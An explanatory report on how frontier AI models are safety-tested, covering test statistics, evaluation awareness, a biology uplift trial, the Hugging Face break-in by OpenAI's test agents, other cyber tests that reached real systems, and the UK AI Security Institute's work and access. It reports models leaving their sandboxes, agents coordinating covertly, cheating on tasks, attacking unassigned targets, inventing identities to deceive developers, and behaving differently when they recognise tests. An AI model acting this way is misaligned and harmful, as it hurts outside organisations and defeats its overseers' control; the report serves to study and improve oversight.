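The number of runs therefore matters a great deal when a developer reports a rate of zero. In the test that OpenAI built after the Hugging Face break-in, Sol went beyond its authorised target about half the time and Astra never did. Ten runs would be enough to show that Astra goes beyond its target less often than Sol, but not that it almost never does so.

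More runs also can't fix a bad test. GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, scored 0.4% on ARC-AGI-3 in the harness that discarded its reasoning. Repeating that test a thousand times would have measured very precisely how the model performs without access to its earlier plans. The formula accounts only for bad luck, so a tester who wants to rule out an ability also has to vary the prompts, tools and tasks.

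A second invented example shows how much a clean result should change a decision-maker's mind. Before testing, experts think there is a 20% chance that a new model is dangerous. The test catches 70% of dangerous models and correctly clears 95% of safe ones. Now imagine 1,000 such models:

- 200 are dangerous. The test catches 140 and misses 60.
- 800 are safe. The test clears 760 and wrongly flags 40.

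The test gives a clean result for 820 models, and 60 of these are dangerous. A clean result therefore lowers the chance that a model is dangerous from 20% to about 7%. This is an improvement, but few people would accept a 7% chance of a disaster on the scale that OpenAI's framework describes. A failed test isn't conclusive either. Of the 180 models that the test flags, 40 are safe, so a flagged model has a 78% chance of being dangerous.

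The answer depends heavily on the starting estimate. Someone who thought the model had a 50% chance of being dangerous would still put that chance at 24% after the same clean result, so two honest experts can read the same report and disagree about whether to release the model.

This estimate also depends on the test catching 70% of dangerous models, and nobody knows that rate for a real test. To measure it, testers would need a collection of models they already knew to be dangerous. A second test might help. If its mistakes were independent of the first's, a second clean result would lower the chance of danger from 7% to about 2%. But a model that gets past one test by hiding its behaviour will probably get past a similar test too.

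### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, which may change how it behaves. In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI published a study of training intended to stop models from acting covertly. The trained models misbehaved much less in tests, but they had also become more likely to recognise the tests, so some of the improvement may not have carried over to ordinary use.

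Researchers can check whether recognizing a test changes a model's behavior by suppressing that recognition. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic altered the internal activity of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to make it less likely to express awareness of being tested. In some cases, the model then took more misaligned actions in scenarios designed to tempt it. This is better evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the model's awareness themselves.

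Measuring how often models recognise tests is harder. The simplest method is to count how often they mention being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) collected 3,000 answers from each of six openly available models on MASK, a benchmark of honesty under pressure. At least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no sign of awareness, and most of the rest were ambiguous. Explicit awareness appeared in no more than 0.2% of any model's answers. But a model can recognise a test without mentioning it, so these counts are minimums.

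In Anthropic's audits, an investigator instead uses tools that read a model's internal states, and a judge then scores each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that awareness of being tested seems to have influenced a particular choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts. Earlier models ranged from 32% for Opus 5 to 36% for Opus 5.5. We can't use the gap between 43% and the MASK study's 0.2% to estimate how much awareness goes unstated, because the tests and models differ too much.

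cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic offers little estimate of how awareness changed Mythos 5.2's behaviour. It matters whether the model behaved better or worse in those 43% of transcripts, and by how much. Returning to the invented example, suppose half of the dangerous models that the test would have caught now recognise it and behave well. The test catches 35% of dangerous models instead of 70%, and the chance of danger after a clean result rises from 7% to 15%. If models behave worse when they think a situation is unreal, the test would make them look more dangerous than they are.

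There is some evidence that models can behave worse in tests than in real use. When OpenAI compared the two, models with high rates of "metagaming" (roughly, reasoning about the test instead of the task) respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, which surprised the researchers. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use. A test like this may therefore be good enough to show which of two models is safer, even if it doesn't show how often either will misbehave.

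Anthropic saw something similar after one of its models, Mythos 5, attacked real systems during a faulty evaluation. The company recreated the situation in a simulation and tested two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. They took harmful actions much less often than Mythos 5, though still at rates that concerned the company, and in every case they first stated that the environment was simulated. Because they were right, Anthropic is cautious about what the result means for the real world. A model could also mistake a real system for a simulation.

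Sol's misbehaviour was fairly obvious, which METR took as a reassuring sign that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR might become more concerned if future models misbehave much less in tests, because those models may have learned to avoid detection. It thinks a conventional test before release can't distinguish a well-behaved model from one that hides its misbehaviour well, and that evaluators would need deep access to a developer's internal systems to tell them apart.

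Developers are trying to make their tests more realistic. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes such changes to a tool that uses AI to run long, varied test conversations. OpenAI tests models by having them continue real conversations with identifying details removed. It has found that these tests can also look artificial, for example when a simulated tool gives inconsistent replies. Models are getting better at spotting such mistakes, so a test that convinced one generation may not convince the next.

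### Testing with people in a laboratory

The most direct way to find out whether a model helps people do something dangerous is to give it to some people and not to others. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of this kind with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters off, and the other 76 to use the internet without AI models. Both groups worked on five laboratory tasks that model the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group a sample came from.

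The main measure was whether a participant completed the three core tasks. Four people in the AI group did so (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The ratio between the two rates was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The trial is therefore compatible with AI models cutting a novice's chance of success by three quarters or more than doubling it.

The researchers had expected much higher success rates, about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Because so few people finished, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By a standard approximation, detecting a doubling from 6.6% would take roughly 300 people in each group, about four times as many as took part.

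Other results pointed to a modest benefit. The AI group succeeded more often at growing cells (69% against 55%), although the difference was not statistically significant across all participants. Its members also tended to get further through the steps of each task. The researchers combined the data from all the tasks and estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This estimate is more informative than the main result but deserves less confidence, because the researchers chose the analysis after seeing how few people had finished.

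The trial also shows that a high benchmark score doesn't prove a beginner can get the right answer from a model and use it. The researchers point out that leading models outperform experts on written biology benchmarks, yet novices using such models were no more likely to complete the core tasks than those without them. The models often gave wrong genetic sequences, and novices may not have known enough to spot the errors. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

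The trial ran for eight weeks, with 39 sessions of four hours each in a secure laboratory. Participants attended 37 sessions on average, for a total of more than 22,000 hours, and the organisers paid them by the hour. The last session was in August 2025 and the paper came out in February 2026, by which time Anthropic had moved on to Claude Opus 4.6. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst case, since newer models and better tools could help novices more. The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which a real attacker would have to do. A developer deciding whether to release a model next month can't wait for a trial like this one, and one willing to wait might still not get a clear answer.

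### What a decision-maker needs from a report

Decision-makers will therefore keep relying on imperfect tests, and they can use the results sensibly only if test reports contain enough information. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, suggests asking two questions of a safety evaluation, as of any scientific experiment: what did the researchers measure, and what claims does the measurement support? *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims* argues that developers often skip the second question. They publish seemingly strong results, especially on biology and cyberattacks, without explaining why these indicate that a model is safe.

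A report should describe the elicitation effort, including the harness, so that a reader can judge whether a low score reflects the model or the test. It should also identify the exact checkpoint and configuration. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* argues that evaluators should keep such a record for every evaluation, so that anyone who later finds a fault in the set-up can work out which results it affected.

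The report should also give the number of runs and a range of uncertainty. For example, one of Anthropic's thresholds applies when AI progress doubles in speed. The commentator thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, cites an estimate of 1.88 times for Mythos 5.2, which is below the threshold, but the 95% interval runs from 1.62 to 2.28. When the analysts refitted their model 100 times, 32 of the results were 2 or more. Anthropic decided that the released model had not met the threshold. thezvi argues that nobody could rule it out on those numbers, and he is right, because the interval includes 2. A company would do better to decide before it sees the result whether a one-in-three chance is enough to trigger the threshold.

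Finally, the report should state what the testers did not test. *Declare and Justify* (2024) argues that in any safety plan, developers should state and defend the assumptions behind their evaluations, such as that the tests cover the important ways a model could cause harm. Readers can then challenge assumptions they would otherwise have missed.

An adequate summary can be short, as in this invented example: "The model completed 0 of 59 attacks on a simulated company network, so its success rate in this set-up is probably below 5%. Two engineers spent three weeks improving its tools, and each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens. We tested the checkpoint of 3 March with refusals removed. We did not test it with extra training, against active defenders or with a skilled human helping." A board member who read this would know that the result doesn't cover a skilled attacker using the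 model as an assistant, and could ask for that test before approving the release.

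## When should a model be tested, and can testing itself do harm?

Some dangers begin before release, while a company is training a model or when its own staff start using it, and others appear months after release. Developers therefore need to test at several points in a model's life, not only before release. They also need to contain the tests. Between April and July 2026, models undergoing cyber tests by OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute broke into real organisations' systems or targeted real people.

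### Four moments for testing

Tests during training can reveal bad behavior as it develops. If a model cheats on a training task and is rewarded, it becomes more likely to cheat again. A developer who notices can fix the task or return to an earlier checkpoint. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) called for earlier testing and pointed out that training a model is much less reversible than using it internally or releasing it. Although a company can withdraw a product, a thief can copy a dangerous model as soon as it exists.

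Early tests may also catch a scheming model, one that covertly pursues goals its developers didn't intend. *We need 3rd party training run assessments*, an essay from Apollo Research, argues that such a model escapes detection only if it hides its actions well and testers can't read its reasoning. An earlier checkpoint might hide its actions less well, or its reasoning might be easier to follow. The essay accepts that scheming might be undetectable at every stage, in which case earlier tests wouldn't help. Tests during training also can't show everything the finished model can do, or check the filters that will be applied in public use.

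Before internal deployment, testers can look for behaviour that would be dangerous once staff give the model access to the company's code and computers. They can't learn much about misuse by the public this early, and the results come too late to prevent harm during training or the tests themselves.

Some safety claims need evidence from more than one stage. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) argues that developers can safely continue developing frontier AI only if they can make four claims with confidence:

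- Training did not reward the model for subverting its developers' controls.
- Strong tests found no tendency to do so.
- The model never attempted it during internal use.
- The developer would detect any reasoning about it.

Testing the finished model provides evidence mainly about its tendencies. Supporting the other claims requires examining training records, logs of internal use and the monitoring system.

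The best time to test for misuse by outsiders is just before public release, because the developer can examine the same version and filters that customers will get. METR agreed in 2025 that testing then can prevent many harms, such as criminals using a model for cyberattacks. But testing just before release is too late to stop earlier theft of the model or damage inside the company, and it can't anticipate everything that users will try after release.

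Tests after release can catch changes in how people use a model. As the ARC-AGI-3 results showed, a better harness can greatly raise a model's score without further training. But testing after release can't undo earlier harm, and a developer can't take back a model it has published for anyone to download.

### Could a final test have caught the Hugging Face incident?

On 29 September 2026, Apollo Research argued that testing only the final checkpoint could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. It also gave three general reasons why such testing is not enough: some of the worst risks may arise during internal deployment, many risks depend as much on a company's monitoring and procedures as on the model, and a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Apollo concluded that meaningful outside testing needs embedded evaluators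 with the same access as employees.

The incident happened while OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software, with their usual safeguards turned off to measure their full ability. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the company launched tens of thousands of agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data.

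OpenAI's technical report of 26 August gives this sequence of events:

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 12–26 May | Agents in research runs began leaving messages for one another, and some reached the internet without permission | An internal team saw some of this activity |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert about a cyber test | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
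| 4–5 July | A shared internal service failed, and responders found that agents had taken control of it | Took the service offline, rebuilt it and resumed cyber tests on 7 July |
| 8 July | Agents reached the internet again | Did not connect this activity to an attack until 20 July |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face's systems | Did not yet know of the break-in |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced that someone had attacked it | Contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask about its own data |
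| 19–20 July | A new alert led OpenAI to stolen Hugging Face credentials | Stopped the test and told Hugging Face that OpenAI's models were probably involved |
| 21 July | The public learned of OpenAI's role | Published its first disclosure |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises this as a failure both to notice warning signs and to act on them.

The case against relying on a final test is sound. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the attack to an internal research model that the company never intended to release. A rule requiring testing before release would not have applied to it.

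There is also good evidence that the behaviour developed during training. When OpenAI reviewed its records, it found that cheating had increased over the training runs behind the incident. In one run, agents also became much more likely to share information they were not supposed to. Some had been rewarded for going outside the limits of their tasks. An assessor who examined those runs in May or June could have seen the pattern.

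This evidence comes only from OpenAI. METR and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days investigating at OpenAI, but they concentrated on 7 to 13 July and did not cover the earlier incidents in training. OpenAI's account is still fairly credible because it reflects badly on the company. But OpenAI already knew what behaviour it was looking for, and an assessor in May would have had less idea.

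Apollo's claim is a little too strong for the other model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol. METR's ordinary tests in June had already found that Sol tended to cheat, though they could not have shown that hundreds of agents would cooperate to attack another company.

The incident is weaker evidence that embedded evaluators are necessary. OpenAI's employees already had the access that Apollo wants for outsiders, and some of them saw warning signs in May and June, but no one understood those signs and stopped the work. An embedded evaluator, with no product schedule to protect, might have been more alert but would still have needed a way to get the test stopped. OpenAI claims that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. If so, better internal monitoring might have been enough, provided that staff acted on the alert.

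Apollo also has a stake in the answer, because it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator when it made the argument. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced in November that six Apollo staff would spend four months at OpenAI, examining training, evaluations and internal deployment. The pilot will be a better test of Apollo's proposal than the Hugging Face incident, because it may show whether outsiders notice things that employees miss.

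### What should trigger a new test?

Developers' early policies timed tests by computing power and the calendar. OpenAI's 2023 framework called for new evaluations when a model's effective computing power, a measure that also counts more efficient training methods, more than doubled. Anthropic's first policy used a fourfold increase and a three-month interval. Both companies have since rewritten their policies. OpenAI now reviews models at each stage, and Anthropic publishes Risk Reports.

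A rule based on computing power is easy to check, but it can miss a change in what a company trains a model to do. The research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, so it might not have triggered a new test. OpenAI had trained it to be unusually persistent and to work with other agents, and both traits mattered in the attack.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has suggested triggers tied more closely to a model's abilities. Developers would test again when a model beats the previous best score on general benchmarks, or when they make a major change to a released system, such as adding web search or letting customers train the model further. They would also test again when outsiders invent something that could draw out new abilities, such as better software for running agents.

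These triggers would catch changes that a computing-power rule might miss, but each has gaps. A benchmark score measures ability, so it may not change when a model becomes more willing to cheat. A rule about new tools works only if the developer knows which tools the model has. For example, OpenAI gave its agents a service for installing software, and they used it as a message board. A company also can't respond to an outside advance it hasn't heard about, such as one that criminals have kept secret.

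Testing at fixed intervals doesn't depend on anyone noticing a change, but it can leave long gaps between tests. If a new danger is equally likely to arise at any time, a company that tests every six months will run its next test three months later on average. The first message between OpenAI's agents came on 12 May and the break-in began 60 days later, on 11 July, so even tests every three months could have missed the whole sequence.

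An incident is an obvious reason to test again, but by then the harm may have happened. Staff also have to recognise that an incident has occurred. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders connected the alert to the cyber test and to messages between agents, but let the test continue.

Repeating the test may not explain what went wrong. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes a fuller inquiry, in which investigators would establish which safeguards were active and whether agents deceived people or worked together. They would then ask whether particular training runs had rewarded the behaviour, and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the cause. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months, and suggests that investigators could publish the basic facts sooner by doing a narrower investigation.

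A company could not run a full inquiry into every minor failure. California's attorney general, who sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleges that the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. If that number is even roughly right, developers need to decide in advance which incidents are serious enough for a full inquiry. OpenAI is developing a severity scale for such decisions.

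### Other tests that reached real systems

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July led Anthropic to check its own tests. Paganini's *Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, disclosed that Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. In each case, a model reached the internet while working in, or interacting with, a test environment supplied by another company.

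Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model treated real systems as part of the exercise, according to Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*. Paganini adds that the models behaved differently from one another once there was evidence that the targets were real. A faulty set-up can therefore explain how a model reached a real system, but it may not explain why the model continued despite that evidence.

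Anthropic began its review on 23 July and suspended all its cyber evaluations that day. It had identified the three incidents by 24 July and told the affected organisations and its testing partner on 27 July, about three months after the earliest incident in April. An AI-generated summary in OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) lists a temporary halt to training, stronger security and organisational changes among the results. METR is now investigating these incidents too, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

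AISI deliberately gave models internet access when testing them on cyber challenges, Scientific American reports, so the agents did not have to escape from anything. In 122 runs with seven models, AISI found 19 actions outside the scope of the test, all in 10 runs. Mythos 5 accounted for 17, and the other two came from a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol with its cyber filters off.

Some of the actions targeted real people. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 made a sustained and possibly deceptive attempt to get an outside maintainer of a software project to accept its code, and the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence that anyone came to harm. In its technical paper, quoted by the developer Simon Willison, AISI dates the activity to 25–28 July and leaves open how far the model recognised that it was dealing with real people. If the model did not recognise this, the main fault lay in how AISI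 set up the test, but if it did, the result would also be worrying evidence about the model.

AISI declared a security incident and contained it within about an hour of discovering it. AISI disclosed the incident publicly on 4 August. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that another independent tester announced further cases the same day. OpenAI confirmed that two outside partners had found its models exceeding the limits of their tests, in incidents unrelated to Hugging Face.

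### What a safe test requires

These cases call for several kinds of isolation. OpenAI's agents had no direct internet access, but they could reach a shared service that had it. Anthropic relied on another company's test environment, and AISI chose to allow internet access. OpenAI now requires high-risk work to run in separate virtual machines behind two independent layers of network controls, so that one failure should not let an agent out.

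Isolation matters most in capability evaluations, because testers often remove the safeguards that apply to ordinary users. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, models' tendency to attack outside systems during a cyber test fell more than a hundredfold when they ran the same test with the instructions and software used in OpenAI's products. OpenAI has an interest in showing that its products are safe, but the result also implies that a test can be much more dangerous than the product. A tester who needs live internet access for realism could restrict a model to systems whose owners have agreed to take part.

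Each test also needs a named person who is accountable for how it runs. At OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand the significance of the agents' messages in early July, although other staff had seen some of them in May. When a test involves an outside partner, each side can even more easily assume that the other has checked the set-up. Anthropic said it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone", which is a sensible rule for any company that commissions a test.

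The owner should check the tasks as well as the security. No model has ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test that led to the Hugging Face attack, and some appear to be impossible. Of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board, 93% were among these 198. OpenAI says the agents were looking for answers online, while METR thinks they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. On either account, removing impossible tasks would have given them less reason to cheat.

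People affected by a test need to hear about it quickly, even before the tester knows exactly what happened. OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it found the connection, but by then Hugging Face had spent days investigating an attack without knowing who was behind it. Other testers need warnings too. Anthropic knew by 24 July that Mythos 5 had broken into a real system, and AISI's runs with the same model began to go wrong the next day. Anthropic disclosed the break-in publicly on 30 July. If it had immediately warned everyone testing Mythos 5, AISI might have turned off internet access.

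Finally, someone must be able to stop a test and know when to do so. OpenAI's agents went from running commands on one Hugging Face machine to administrative control across several groups of machines in under 13 hours, so waiting until the next morning could be too late. Under OpenAI's new rules, the most serious alerts go to staff at any hour. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are expected to pause the work. On 27 June, by contrast, the test continued because staff saw no need to stop it. OpenAI is also building a way to end tests automatically if nobody responds. AISI contained its incident about an hour after discovering it, but the agents had been active over four days, which suggests that an automatic stop would be useful.

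## What do the UK's institute and its counterparts test, and what can they compel?

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) can't make a developer hand over a model, fix a fault or delay a release. It is the best-funded government agency that regularly tests powerful AI models, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. Companies give AISI models before release under voluntary agreements, but a request from Washington in September 2026 put that access in doubt.

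### How the institute works

The idea for the UK's institute came out of a 2023 meeting in Downing Street between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They told him that AI's abilities were accelerating, he recalls in The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times profile. Sunak announced the AI Safety Institute that November. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, changed "Safety" to "Security". In a letter to a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that the new name better reflected a focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse.

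By May 2026 the institute had about 100 staff, drawn from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies. The government has backed it with £360 million, and Reporter.gr's *ΗΠΑ*, a Greek news report, puts its annual budget at about £66 million. Its American counterpart was due to receive about $10 million in 2026. The institute pays most staff no more than £145,000, and many turned down far larger sums from AI companies. Its chair, the investor Ian Hogarth, sold his stake in Anthropic when he joined.

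The institute relied on voluntary access to models. Rowe's *MPs on AI* reports that a committee of MPs found in 2024 that some developers had not let it test their models before release. By April 2026 AISI's position was much stronger. It was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive Claude Mythos Preview for safety testing, and it published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model.

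AISI sometimes gets more access than a customer would. For GPT-6 Astra, it could read the model's full chain of thought, the private reasoning a model writes before it answers. But companies don't tell AISI how they train their leading models, so it can't look for the causes of a problem in the training records.

AISI needs no permission to test open-weight models, because their developers publish the files for anyone to download. In July 2026 it reported that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. An institute that lost access to closed models could therefore still test open ones to learn roughly what closed models could do half a year earlier.

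The institute tests what models can do in cyberattacks, chemistry and biology, and studies whether they can manipulate people or recognise that they are being tested. It also tests their safeguards. In spring 2026, its red team took about six hours to get OpenAI's newest chatbot to provide hacking tips. The team tells the company what it found, and the company tries to fix the problem and reports back. The institute has found major gaps in every leading model it has tested.

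The UK's institute (AISI) publishes papers, summaries and some of its testing software, but it shares much of its research only with certain companies and government agencies. Restricting access protects details that an attacker could use, but it also makes it hard for outsiders to check how often a company fixes the problems AISI finds.

Businesses can act on some test findings whether or not the developer changes anything. In the UK government's *Open letter to businesses on AI cyber threats* (15 April 2026), ministers used AISI's tests of Anthropic's Mythos to warn companies that AI could now do attack work that once required rare expertise.

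### Attacks on simulated company networks

AISI's best-known test is "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it. AISI has since reported results for more models and two other simulations.

| Published | Simulated network | Model | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
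| May 2026 | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 3 of 10 |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Cooling Tower includes the kind of equipment that controls industrial processes and, like The Last Ones, has no active defenders. The first Mythos checkpoint failed there, but the AI Security Institute noted that it got stuck in the ordinary office systems, so the failure revealed little about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

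Ten attempts can't measure a success rate precisely. If the two Mythos checkpoints had been equally good at The Last Ones, the newer one would still have led by at least this much by chance nearly one time in five. The newer checkpoint's success on Cooling Tower makes a real improvement more likely. AISI's figure for GPT-5.5 also changed within weeks. It was first 2 of 10, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

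AISI tracks the rate of improvement with a separate set of shorter tasks. It measures a task's length by the time a human expert would need, and estimates the length of task that each model completes 80% of the time. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was every 4.7 months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

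METR's results for software tasks imply a similar doubling time, 4.2 months. The agreement is useful because the two organisations used different tasks. However, AISI's tasks had become too easy to measure how good the best models were. Only six would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even with a deliberately low limit of 2.5 million tokens.

AISI therefore built Zero Energy, a simulated company that does sensitive research. It has stronger defences than the earlier networks and no deliberately planted way in. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes the results, which AISI published on 1 December. The models had to gain administrative control of the research systems. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve of its runs, which implies, with 95% confidence, that its true success rate in this set-up is above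 78%. It typically took 15.4 hours and cost $168 per run, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

That set-up still favoured the attacker. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards and one of the network's Windows protections, and nobody was watching for intruders. The network was also small and used no cloud services, unlike most real companies. Mathur explains in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a configuration error gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI had intended, which made the network easier to break into than it should have been. GPT-5.6 Sol probably had the same advantage and, if so, the error doesn't explain why the newer models did better.

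Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, warned that the test didn't prove AI could reliably break into any well-defended organisation, but he still advised organisations to revisit their risk assessments. AISI ran these tests without internet access, a sensible precaution after its live-internet runs in July had reached real people.

### When Astra attacked targets nobody had assigned

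Before GPT-6 Astra's release, AISI also ran a propensity evaluation to see whether the model would attack outside the limits of its task. AISI published the results on 28 September, 25 days after OpenAI began releasing the model.

Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, placed models in simulations of difficult cybersecurity tests. Each model had an authorised target, earlier attempts on that target had failed, and internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. Other AI models simulated the computers and people involved, so no real system was at risk. The researchers had an AI model write 100 scenarios and ran each one five times. They turned off Astra's cyber classifiers, filters meant to block this kind of activity, to see what the model itself would do.

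They looked for supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker puts malicious code into software that others rely on. Astra carried out such an attack in 29.2% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-5.5 never did, though AISI tested it on fewer scenarios. Astra also invented identities to deceive software developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews.

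Clearer instructions made Astra attack much less often. In the ten scenarios where it had misbehaved most in early testing, it attacked in 26 of 50 runs. When the researchers added a line saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope, it attacked in 4 of 49. The researchers chose these scenarios for their high rate of misbehavior, so 26 of 50 overstates how often Astra attacks in general. The 4 remaining attacks are still worrying, because the added line left little room for misunderstanding.

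In the same ten scenarios, Astra asked for permission to do something specific in 82% of runs. The automated reply was always to proceed using its best judgement, and in 44% of runs Astra treated this as permission. Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked. Asking is useful if a person is there to refuse, but companies increasingly leave agents to work alone. Automated replies like AISI's are a standard part of such tests.

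The main doubt is whether Astra realised that the scenario wasn't real. Souly and colleagues think such a realisation may have caused some of the attacks, but still find the behaviour concerning. They also point out that some runs ended before the model could finish an attack, so longer runs might have produced higher rates.

OpenAI's own tests had ranked the two models the other way round. Astra did far better than Sol in the test that OpenAI built after the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI also simulated more than 54,000 coding tasks from its own staff, and Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Both sets of results could be right, because OpenAI and AISI modelled their tests on different kinds of incident. Astra may have improved in the situations OpenAI examined without learning a general rule about staying within its task. Someone who read only OpenAI's results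 would have had no reason to suspect this.

### The dispute over access

AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged in a September 2026 letter to a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had not given AISI its Mythos 5.1 model. Anthropic said this was because only a set of American organisations had the model, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*. De Zoete pointed out that AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release and still had early access to other leading models.

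On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep their newest models from AISI until American authorities had tested them. The companies had launched Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna two days earlier. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reports that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior American official told Politico that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model". A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, whose account appears in Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

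The stated reason was that Washington wanted to make sure American systems were secure before it shared the models with its partners. That concern is reasonable when a model can find unknown flaws in software. But the delay also meant that, if the developer released a model in the meantime, people in Britain could be using it before a British institute could test it.

The request could have an effect without being a legal order. AISI had no right to the models, so the companies could withhold them without breaking any British rule, and they had good reasons to stay on friendly terms with their own government. Because the United Kingdom has no major AI developer of its own, AISI depends on decisions made in another country.

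Washington reversed its position on Britain's testing of AI models in October, the Telegraph reported on the 11th. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) also carried the news. The White House and the two companies did not immediately comment. On 12 October Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, who had reportedly lobbied for the change, announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models.

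The only example Narayan named was Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. The reported request had concerned OpenAI and Anthropic, so the example did not show that those two companies had resumed sharing. AISI's December results for GPT-6.2 Astra are better evidence that the institute kept its access to OpenAI's models. Narayan was confident about the new arrangement, but warned that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

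The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that on 24 October the government announced an extra £120 million for AISI and £100 million for a new laboratory to detect and track biological threats. The £120 million would fund AISI for nearly two years at its recent budget. It could pay for more staff, harder simulations and more runs of each test. It can't secure access to the models, although developers have more reason to work with a better institute.

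### The institutes abroad

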